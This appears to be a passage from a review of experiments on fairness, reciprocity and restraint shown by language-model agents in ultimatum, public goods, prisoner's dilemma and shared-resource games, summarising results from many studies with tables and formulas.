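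Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in both roles, with pots from $10 to $10,000. They asked each model how much it would offer and, separately, the smallest share it would accept. The last column of the table shows the threshold formula applied to their averages.

| Model (Araujo and Uhlig) | Mean offer, per cent | Mean lowest acceptable share, per cent | Implied α |
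|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | about 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |

One pair of weights fits GPT-5 mini fairly well, but both weights are close to zero, so it behaves like a player with no concern for fairness. The mean offers of Gemma 3 and DeepSeek could fit a β below one half if those models expect others to be harder to satisfy than themselves. No pair fits the mean offers of Mistral or Llama 3.2, which are above half. Offering more than half costs the proposer money and leaves it with less than the responder, so a player who dislikes inequality would never do it.

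The average for Llama 3.3 combines very different offers. In Araujo and Uhlig's estimates for a 10-dollar pot with another AI as responder, it offered about 92 per cent of the pot when it decided for itself and about 20 per cent when it advised a person. The responder was the same in both cases, so the gap is unlikely to come from different expectations of refusal.

Such extreme offers may be less common in consumer products. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (2026), Gu repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, and all five offered between 30 and 47 per cent on average. That is close to what people offer, but the risk of refusal could explain it as well as fairness could.

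### Taking away the power to refuse

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other must accept the division, so the first player has no refusal to fear. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games, with 150 replies for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth. The table shows their results for seven of the models, averaged over five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees.

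| Average share given, per cent (Polachek and colleagues) | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 37 |
| Opus 4.1 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 22 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 5 |

The names are the ones in the paper, although the identifiers it lists for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

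Five of the ten models gave more when the other player could refuse, as people usually do. Opus gave almost nothing in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, so most of its ultimatum offer was due to caution about being refused. GPT-5.1 still gave about a third in the dictator game, so it must have had some other reason for part of its offer.

The other five gave less when the recipient could refuse. Neither selfishness nor inequity aversion predicts this, because the threat of refusal can only be a reason to offer more. GPT-4's dictator gifts imply a β above one half, so it should have offered half in the ultimatum game too. The instructions may partly explain the lower offers. In both versions, proposers read that giving the minimum would earn them the most, but the ultimatum version included a longer argument for this. Polachek and colleagues took most of this wording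 from an experiment in Indian villages, where people who read it offered only 19 per cent on average.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these estimates assume that an agent's choices directly reflect what it values. But a responder who refuses a good offer may have misjudged it, and some of the small models in the SILICA study had no consistent threshold. Calculating α from such refusals would count errors as a preference for fairness.

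Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and errors together. Their October 2026 study covers Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Apart from a scale factor, they assume that an agent values an outcome as

$$U = w(1-a)\,x_i + wa\,x_j - q\,|x_i - x_j| + vE$$

where $x_i$ is its own earnings, $x_j$ its partner's and *E* an environmental result. The weights *w*, *q* and *v* are for money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. A second set of parameters describes how the agent might fall short of its own preferences: by choosing inconsistently, looking only one round ahead, discounting later rounds, repeating its last move or acting at random. The procedure then looks for the combinations of weights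 and errors that make the observed choices most probable.

The three models played a public goods game, a shared-resource game and a collective-risk game, each with a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed. Without a persona, all three had an equality weight close to zero. The method could detect such a weight, because the average estimate rose to 0.98 out of 1 when the researchers told the models to care only about reducing inequality.

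The equality weight was also near zero in a separate set of 15 simple choice tasks, such as dividing money with another person. In those tasks the models valued the partner's earnings about as much as their own, but in the games they put almost all the weight on their own. Even valuing both incomes equally would not explain an even split in the ultimatum game, because a player who does so without caring about the gap between them is indifferent between 50–50 and 90–10, which have the same total.

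Abels and colleagues did not test ultimatum bargaining, and they used a single equality weight for both being behind and being ahead. An agent that disliked being behind but enjoyed being ahead could therefore appear neutral. Still, their results give little reason to expect these models to show a general aversion to inequality without being asked to.

### Telling the players what to value

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents behave more like people by giving each one a "prosocial belief" (Greedy, Fair or Selfless) and varying the instructions for reasoning. Some agents received no such instructions, and others were told to think step by step. The rest were told to use theory of mind, which meant reasoning about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both.

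Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played 2,700 games in which they bargained over how to split 10 dollars. If a player refused an offer, the game went to another round, for up to five rounds in total, so refusing early cost much less than in the ordinary ultimatum game.

The assigned belief mattered most. Fair proposers came closest to the study's human norms, and two Fair players always reached agreement. Agents usually chose a strategy that matched their belief but carried it out mildly. Greedy proposers kept 60 to 64 per cent on average, below their norm of at least 70. A correction in October 2026 reversed part of the original analysis. In the corrected analysis, strategies that match the assigned belief are closer to the norms in nearly every case.

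Compared with step-by-step reasoning, reasoning about the other player reduced proposers' distance from the norm by 0.16, but giving no reasoning instruction reduced it by almost as much (0.14). Responders benefited more when deciding what to accept. Reasoning about both players' minds reduced their distance by 0.25 compared with step-by-step reasoning, while giving no instruction increased it by 0.26. For refusals, none of the theory-of-mind instructions did significantly better than step-by-step reasoning. When Yadav and colleagues allowed for similarities between games, the effects of beliefs largely held up but most of the effects of reasoning did not.

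These norms also represent human behaviour poorly. Yadav and colleagues chose the ranges themselves from earlier research and set the norm for a Fair player at exactly half. An agent that offered 40 per cent, the human average, would score worse than one that always offered 50. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether agents told to be fair split the money evenly.

### A preference for equality or a well-known answer

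An agent that prefers equality should show that preference across roles and games. Gemma-7B offered nearly half but accepted almost any offer, and GPT-4 gave half in the dictator game but much less in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse. These choices look more like separate answers to each question than the result of one pair of weights.

In both examples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning that Polachek and colleagues publish, the reasoning includes the research findings that people often refuse offers below 20 per cent and that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 per cent. The model then offers 5 rupees out of 20, mainly because a lower offer might be rejected. It uses the published results to predict what responders will accept and so protect its own earnings.

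Araujo and Uhlig concluded from their models' explanations that copying published results played little or no role in the offers, but they warn that such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its offer. For instance, Mistral's explanation for giving away 9 dollars out of 10 was that it would avoid refusal, although an even split would satisfy any responder who dislikes inequality. In the abstract of a later version of their paper, they attribute the very generous offers to the risk of refusal.

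Small changes in wording can also shift offers, which is evidence against a stable preference. Polachek and colleagues' prompt already told models to respond as if they were human, yet repeating that request near the end raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by about 30 percentage points. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises a similar doubt about responders. It suggests that models refuse more offers when made to act sad or disgusted partly because their training data describe this effect in people.

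Some models may still have a preference for equality. The best evidence is that GPT-5.1 gave money away in the dictator game, where the recipient could not refuse it and the instructions had pointed out that giving would cost the model money. But its average gift rose from 13 per cent of a 2,000-rupee stake to 47 per cent of a 200,000-rupee stake, whereas a player who put fixed weights on its own payoff and on equality would give the same share at every stake.

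## Reciprocity and punishment in repeated group games

Unlike inequity aversion, which depends on how money is divided, reciprocity depends on how the other players have behaved. In *Fairness and Retaliation*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) define reciprocity as a response in kind to helpful or harmful acts. Repaying kindness is positive reciprocity, and retaliating is negative reciprocity. Many people do both even with strangers, when it costs them money and can't bring any later reward.

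Unconditional generosity and calculated cooperation can both look like reciprocity. Unconditional generosity, which Fehr and Gächter call altruism, does not depend on what others have done, so a generous player keeps giving to a free-rider. In calculated cooperation, a selfish player may return a favour in order to receive another one later, and will stop when no rounds remain. To identify reciprocity, an experiment has to vary what the others do and remove any future benefit from responding to it.

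### Measuring conditional cooperation

In a public goods game, positive reciprocity takes the form of conditional cooperation. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured it in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* among 44 students in Zurich, using the four-player game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 per token. Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. They then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens.

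A die roll picked one member of each group whose table would count. The other three gave their ordinary contributions, and the chosen member gave the amount listed in the table for the average of those contributions. Any row could affect real earnings, so students had a reason to take every row seriously. They also knew they would play only once, so they could not encourage the others to give more later, and a selfish player would write 0 in every row.

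Thirteen of the 44 students contributed nothing, whatever the others gave. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Four of them matched the others' average exactly, but most gave somewhat less, and only 11.9 per cent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the average they responded to. Six more students raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens, then lowered them again. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and confirmed that conditional cooperation is the most common pattern.

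### Why human contributions fall

If each player gives 80 per cent of what the others gave on average in the previous round, contributions fall from 10 tokens to about 1.3 by round ten. Contributions also fall if three players match the others' previous average exactly and the fourth is a free-rider who gives nothing. Each matcher then sees the others give, on average, two-thirds of the matcher's own contribution, and by round ten the matchers give only about 0.3 tokens.

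More generally, suppose that all players start at the same level, and that each then gives a fixed amount *a* plus *b* tokens for every token in the others' last average. Contributions in round *t* are then

$$g_t = a + b\,g_{t-1}$$

and, if *b* is between 0 and 1, they move towards *a*/(1 − *b*). Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students fill in the contribution table and also play ten rounds in changing groups. The average table had *a* = 0.956 and *b* = 0.425, so a group that followed it from a start of 10 tokens would drop to 5.2 in the next round and eventually to about 1.7.

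Real contributions fall more slowly because people revise their expectations gradually. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game with the students' own tables and this gradual revision, the results closely followed the real decline. When they assumed that everyone matched exactly, contributions stayed level. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that the decline comes mainly from imperfect matching, and that free-riders only speed it up. The students' tables were much the same whether they filled them in before or after playing the ten rounds, which counts against the idea that experience had taught them to be selfish.

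Agents whose contributions stay level or rise are therefore not reciprocating as people do. They could still be conditional cooperators of another kind, because the contributions of four exact matchers also stay level. The contributions of players with *b* = 0.6, who respond to others more strongly than the average student, would rise towards 15 tokens if these players gave 6 tokens when the others gave nothing. We can't infer from the trend alone whether an agent responds to the others, so an experiment also has to measure the response directly.

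### Teo's 360 combinations

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, measured both the trend and the response in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Four copies of a model played the same public goods game for ten rounds, and Teo compared them with 96 people who had played it in St. Gallen. The study covered every combination of:

- six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters;
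- five temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks its words;
- two levels of quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely;
- base models, which only continue a text, and instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in following instructions;
- neutral, cooperative and competitive framing.

This gave 360 combinations, each with 24 groups of four agents. The human players' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Contributions declined in only a few combinations, by at most 0.63 tokens per round, and Teo attributes these declines to the 3-billion-parameter model under competitive framing.

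| Model size (Teo) | Trend, tokens per round | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +0.24 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 billion | +0.13 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 billion | +0.19 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 billion | +0.13 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 billion | +0.16 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 billion | +0.15 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| People | −0.91 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

The trends for the models are averages over all settings without punishment, while the final contributions come from instruction-tuned models with neutral framing.

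Instruction tuning had the largest effect on first-round contributions. Instruction-tuned models contributed more at first than base models, perhaps because the extra training makes them cooperate by default, but their contributions then rose less steeply. Higher temperatures also made the rise less steep. Larger models started at about the same level as smaller ones but settled at a lower level. Quantisation had no consistent effect.

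Framing made no difference overall, even though the prompts differed a great deal. The cooperative prompt described teammates building up a shared pot. The competitive prompt described rivals and told each agent to maximise its own earnings, so it changed the agent's goal as well as the description of the game. Small models gave more under the competitive prompt than under the cooperative one, while large models gave less. Teo suggests that only the larger models understood what the framing implied.

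### Responding to a stated average

Teo adapted Fischbacher and colleagues' table to measure the response directly. Teo asked an agent to suppose that each of the other three would give a certain amount, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and then to choose its own contribution. Each question was repeated twenty times at each of five temperatures, for three sizes of model.

The 32-billion-parameter model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token the others gave, depending on the temperature. Teo gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. The estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model were between 0.25 and 0.34, but each was less than twice its standard error, so they are weak evidence of any response. The estimates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were between 0.12 and 0.23.

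Teo concludes that the largest model has a conditional response but does not use it to adjust during the game. The results don't establish this, because some conditional cooperators would also produce a level trend. If the 32-billion-parameter model gave 3.4 tokens when the others gave nothing, and 0.57 more for each token they gave, a group of its copies would settle at about 8 tokens, where the model finished under neutral framing. Each copy would be responding to the others in every round, but contributions still would not fall to the human level.

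The students in Fischbacher and colleagues' original study played once, but Teo's prompt told the agent that the same four participants would stay together for ten rounds. An agent might therefore match a high average contribution to keep the others giving, which would be calculated cooperation rather than reciprocity.

### When the game ends

If a player cooperates only for future gain, the chance of further rounds should affect its choices. Teo tested this by comparing the ten-round game with one that continued after each round with a probability of 80 per cent. Selfish players can sustain cooperation in the second game, which lasts five rounds on average. If everyone always gives everything, each player can expect 5 × 32 = 160 tokens. A player who gives nothing earns 44 in the first round and, if the others then stop giving, 20 in each later round, for an expected total of 124.

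The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game than in the ten-round game. Smaller models and all the base models gave about the same in both. The large model's extra giving looks like calculated cooperation, but it also gave its usual amount at four of the five temperatures when the prompt said "This is the final round". A selfish player would give nothing at that point, and people typically give somewhat less than before.

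Giving in the final round is compatible with reciprocity, since a reciprocal player still wants to repay the others when no rounds remain. An agent that ignored the announcement would also give. Teo favours the second explanation because the model reacted to the general description of the game but not to which round it was in.

### Punishment as negative reciprocity

In the basic game, players can retaliate only by free-riding themselves, which hurts cooperators as well as free-riders. Costly punishment lets a player retaliate against a particular person. In some of the experiments that Fehr and Gächter describe, nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not benefit if the target behaved better afterwards. People still punished, and those whose contributions fell further below the others' average lost more income. The pattern was almost the same in groups that stayed together,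 which suggests that people were not punishing mainly for later gain.

In SILICA, Bin Tareaf's agents had a punishment option, which lowered contributions in four of nine models. Teo gave agents the same option, and it lowered the models' final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12 tokens. Changing the word "punishment" to "deduction", "fee" or "points" had no consistent effect on contributions, so an aversion to the word is unlikely to explain the drop.

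In the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents who gave more received more punishment, the opposite of what negative reciprocity would predict. Only the 32-billion-parameter model clearly directed more punishment at low contributors, and even there the option to punish did not raise contributions. Teo treats these patterns as tentative because they changed with the wording, and the 7-billion-parameter model's pattern in the first round was the reverse of its overall pattern.

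Like language-model agents, people in some societies punish high contributors. One explanation is that free-riders who have been punished retaliate against the cooperators. Teo looked for this by comparing the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it dealt in the next, and found almost no relationship (correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.12).

That is weak evidence that the models have no tendency to retaliate. Teo's published punishment prompt lists what everyone contributed in the current round, but not the punishment the agent has already received. An agent that sees only this text doesn't know whether it has been punished. The program also counted any reply it could not read as zero points, which could hide a weak relationship. The finding that punishment did not raise contributions is better supported, because it comes from comparing whole games with and without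 the punishment option.

### Fixed and shuffled partners

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, an experiment from October 2026, provides a second check on whether agents respond to their partners. It tested five small open models over 100 rounds, either with the same partner or with partners who supposedly changed. The payoffs matched those of SILICA's ordinary prisoner's dilemma, except that a lone defector earned 4 points instead of 5. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, in which people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with shuffled ones.

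None of the models showed a drop nearly this large. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma 7B's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. Phi Mini cooperated more with shuffled partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent), as did Llama 3.1 8B. Falcon 7B stayed above 87 per cent in both versions.

Phi Mini's average cooperation with a fixed partner was the furthest below the human average, but its behaviour varied most from round to round, as people's does. Qwen's perfect record of cooperation is hard to interpret because its fixed partner was a copy of itself that also always cooperated, so it never met a defection. A strict reciprocator that began by cooperating would have had the same record.

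The comparison also rests on one run of 100 rounds per model in each version, so chance could explain some of the differences, including Phi Mini's. The shuffled version changed more than the partner, since the agent also received no history of its opponents' moves and played against an agent with no memory. Still, its prompt stated that partners would change, so a player who cooperated mainly to keep a partner's goodwill should have cooperated less. The high rates with shuffled partners fit a cooperative default better than calculated cooperation.

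### Does the model keep to a fixed level?

Teo explains such results by proposing that training attaches a level of play to each type of game, which the model retrieves and keeps to. The idea comes from guessing games, in which a player's level is the number of steps they think ahead. It does not transfer well to public goods games, where a selfish player who thinks even one step ahead gives nothing, whatever the others do. A stronger response to others is therefore a sign of different preferences rather than deeper reasoning.

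More of the evidence fits a looser version of the idea, in which a model has a default level of cooperation for each type of game. This version explains why the large Qwen model gave more in an open-ended game but did not adjust for the final round, and why most of the small models barely reacted to a change of partner. It does not explain why the large model's answers rose and fell with the stated average, although a model can have a default and still move away from it when others behave differently.

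Contributions among agents can also fall. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested three models in a ten-round public goods game at several rates of return. Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and collapsed faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. The paper suggests that models react more pessimistically to early free-riding in Vietnamese. However, the same decline could occur if agents become more selfish as the game goes on, whatever the others do.

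Scripted partners separate these possibilities better than copies do, because the experimenter controls how the partner behaves. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) paired models with either a generous program or an extortionate one for 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The generous program always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections. The extortionate one cooperated just often enough to keep the other player cooperating, but never let that player come out ahead.

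The first set of models, Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cooperated far more with the generous partner. Leaving aside the effects of the other factors, the partner's strategy explained 96 per cent of the variation in Claude 3.5's cooperation, 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 32 per cent for Gemini, compared with 18 per cent for people. Part of this gap is because copies of one model differ less than people do. But these models clearly adjusted their play to their partner, so Teo's finding of a fixed level does not hold for language models in general.

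They also cooperated more with the generous partner in the last round, when a response could no longer benefit them. This fits reciprocity, although a model that didn't take the approaching end into account would do the same. The choices of the newer reasoning models in the study, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, depended mainly on the partner's strategy and on the prompt's description of the partner's reputation. Some kept cooperating in the last round, and others consistently defected. Nearly all cooperated throughout a control game in which cooperating always gave the higher payoff, so they probably didn't defect in the ordinary game because they misunderstood the payoffs.

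Teo's results on last-round behaviour are the least likely to carry over to frontier models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, many much larger than Teo's. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent in the ninth, but never in the tenth, as we would expect if its cooperation were calculated. Teo accepts that models above 32 billion parameters may reason backwards from the last round.

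Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100 per cent cooperation and still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the final round. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in that round. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the final round. The models played against one another and against fixed programs, including one that always defected, so some of the decline may have been a response to partners that had defected. GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, cooperated less than 2.7 per cent of the time in every round.

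These results for frontier models come from two-player games, where an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the partner it is responding to. In a group, withdrawing cooperation also hurts members who are still contributing. An agent that reciprocates well in pairs might therefore play a public goods game quite differently from people.

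## Restraint in using a shared resource

Restraint means taking less from a shared resource than one could, so that the stock survives. A group of agents may empty a lake of fish because of greed, distrust or a lack of foresight. A greedy agent knows that its catch will deplete the lake but takes the fish anyway. A distrustful agent would hold back if the others did, but it expects them to take the fish first. An agent that lacks foresight doesn't work out that its catch will leave fewer fish next month.

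The lake ends up empty in each case, but the remedies differ. Information about the consequences should help an agent that lacks foresight, and a binding limit on everyone should reassure an agent that distrusts the others. A greedy agent will exceed a limit it fully understands whenever it gains by doing so.

### The GovSim lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation that many later studies reuse or adapt. Five copies of one model play fishermen on a lake like the one in the earlier fishing example. The prompt says that each fisherman's goal is to optimise his income over many months. Each month has four steps:

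1. Every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tonnes. The program carries out all the choices at once, and if they exceed the stock, it shares out the fish at random, unit by unit.
2. A moderator announces what each agent caught.
3. The agents discuss the results in a group chat, where they can propose limits.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the lake collapses.

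A group survives if the lake lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and to a river that factories pollute.

The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take in a month without shrinking the next month's stock. If the stock is *h*(*t*) and grows by a factor *g*, the threshold is

$$f(t) = \max\{x : g\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}$$

In a full lake with *g* = 2, this requires 2(100 − *x*) ≥ 100, so the group can take up to 50 tonnes, or 10 each. When the lake holds 80 tonnes, the threshold is 40, or 8 each. Fishing at the threshold keeps a depleted lake at its reduced level. To refill it from 80 tonnes in one month, the group would have to take no more than 30.

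Five agents who each take 10 tonnes a month get 120 tonnes each over the year, compared with 20 if they split the whole lake in the first month. Even a selfish agent that thought ahead would therefore want the group to hold back. But if it expected the other four to ask for everything, it would get more by asking for everything too (about 20 tonnes) than by asking for 10.

Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model.

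| Model (Piatti and colleagues) | Runs that survived, per cent | Mean months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 3.9 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These scores describe the models of early 2024, all long since superseded. The causes of collapse are of more lasting interest.

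Piatti and colleagues also removed the discussion for the four models that survived in more than a tenth of runs, and over-use rose by 22 per cent. Discussion could reduce distrust, since agents can promise to hold back. It could also make up for a lack of foresight, because an agent that has worked out the safe catch can tell the others. The second effect probably mattered, because models that had to choose a catch on their own picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time.

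### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents were not thinking through the effects of their catches. They tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" The prompt added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a specified amount, which is 10 per agent when the resource is at its maximum. Groups then survived four months longer on average.

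In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing game with and without this sentence, running each version three times per model.

| Mean months survived (Curvo and colleagues) | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 2 | 12 |
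| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 1 | 1 |

The sentence gives an agent no new reason to care about the others, and it wouldn't help an agent that already understood the danger but expected its neighbours to strip the lake. So the models that went from surviving one or two months to surviving twelve had most likely lacked foresight, and their earlier collapses are not evidence of greed. Their later survival isn't evidence of concern for others either, because keeping to 10 tonnes was also the way to reach the goal of a high long-run income.

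GPT-4o's results support this reading. Without the sentence, its groups survived but caught only 59 per cent of what the lake could sustainably yield. With it, they caught 97 per cent. The increase is more likely to come from learning the safe limit than from greater concern for others, which would hardly make agents fish more.

The prompt still combines a moral question with a number, and agents may have read the number as a quota. Separating their effects would require giving some agents only the question and others only the number.

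Curvo and colleagues built a version of the fishing game with the same mathematical structure, in which housemates must remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. Eight of eleven models survived every run without any hint, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishing game, so a missing calculation also can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the models work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Some models may also tend to pick large numbers, which would deplete the fish in one game but remove more trash in the other.

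Mixed groups provide more evidence that some agents that overused the resource only needed information to stop. GPT-4o-mini typically overfished in the first month, then cut back when DeepSeek-V3 agents proposed a limit. One GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents never caused a collapse, but two GPT-4o-mini agents with three DeepSeek-V3 agents did in two of three runs. In a group with four GPT-4-turbo agents, a single GPT-4o-mini agent was enough to cause a collapse, and the lake lasted less than four months on average.

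That result could have occurred because the agents adopted their limit too late. Once one agent's catch of 20 tonnes has cut the lake to 80 tonnes, five catches of 10 tonnes a month shrink it to 60, then to 20, and empty it in the fourth month. Agents can therefore empty a depleted lake by keeping to a limit that was safe when the lake was full.

Piatti and colleagues also tested how groups of GPT-4o agents fared when joined by a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. Later researchers have used GovSim to test other prompts, including the descriptions of relationships between agents in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

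### Short horizons and distrust in newer models

Newer models also over-use shared resources. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 as households that draw on a shared energy reserve at night. Four copies of the same model played the households, each with the goal of keeping its own electricity running. They could not talk to one another or see how much the others withdrew.

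All three models preserved the reserve when it could replenish itself as fast as the households needed energy. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent above the maximum replenishment rate, they all drew the reserve down too far and so reduced their own later supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The models behaved more like selfish users who care much less about the future, so selfishness alone does not explain the depletion. But an agent would also have a reason to draw on the reserve early if it expected the others to drain it.

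Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, looked more directly at expectations about others. They ran GovSim without discussion, using Qwen3.5-35B. The resource lasted about 3 of the 12 months with ordinary reasoning, and about 2, 4 and 6 months with three methods that have each agent predict what the others will do. Yuan and colleagues attribute these early collapses to distrust, because an agent that predicts the others will harvest has a reason to harvest first. But predicting the others did not always shorten the resource's life, since it lasted longer with two of the three methods than with ordinary reasoning.

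With the paper's own method, the resource lasted much longer, about 10 months. Each agent works out from the rules how the group should divide the resource, then takes its own share. The method doesn't require agents to value one another's income, so its success suggests that the agents had previously lacked a shared plan rather than goodwill.

Binding rules are another remedy for distrust, because agents no longer have to rely on each other's goodwill. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short programs and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 tonnes a month and had to leave the game if it could not meet this need from its catch or savings. The study tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

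When the lake could easily feed everyone, 52.5 per cent of communities that could only talk lasted 12 months without anyone starving, compared with 75 per cent of those that could also pass laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple tests. Agents most often proposed limits on catches, but every agent could also learn the safe amount from such a law, so it could help agents who lacked foresight as well as those who distrusted each other. When the lake could sustainably yield only 28 tonnes a month and the five agents needed 35 in total, restraint alone could not have fed them all, and almost no community avoided starvation, with or without laws.

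### When one agent can take what remains

In these games every agent has the same powers. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more, following a laboratory experiment with people. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to 120 dollars, so they can safely take 60 in total, or 15 each. If player *i* takes $z_i$ and the group leaves *R*, that player earns

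$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{R}{4}$$

A player who takes 3 dollars more earns an extra 1 dollar but loses 75 cents from their share of the remainder, for a net gain of 25 cents. Each of the other three players loses 75 cents.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and can take up to 30 dollars each. In the boss version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit. In the king version, one agent also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king can also announce a false figure for the size of the pool before the others choose.

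| Runs that survived 12 rounds, per cent (Borah) | Equal | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from five runs. Across all eleven models, survival rates fell by an average of 35 per cent with a boss, 73 per cent with a king and 87 per cent with a king who could misreport. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models, their results barely changed, so the unequal rules caused the fall in survival rather than the words.

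Lack of foresight explains these collapses less well than those in GovSim. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, and all six models in the table preferred a sustainable strategy to an immediate grab in at least 92 per cent of questions. Yet GPT-4o-mini took 73 dollars on average in its first round as king, which earned it only about 6 dollars more in that round than taking nothing and ended the game. Its groups averaged 11 dollars per player, compared with 238 for GPT-4o's. The king would have earned a higher total for itself by waiting, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have failed to apply a strategy it could identify.

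GPT-5's collapses look more like the result of distrust. Its leaders took about the same share of what the others had left, 37 to 38 per cent, whether they were bosses or kings. The other three agents changed much more, exceeding their fair share of the safe catch in 8 per cent of choices under a boss and 64 per cent under a king. In their written reasoning, they often treated cooperation as pointless when nothing limited the king. The possibility of a seizure may have been enough to end their restraint.

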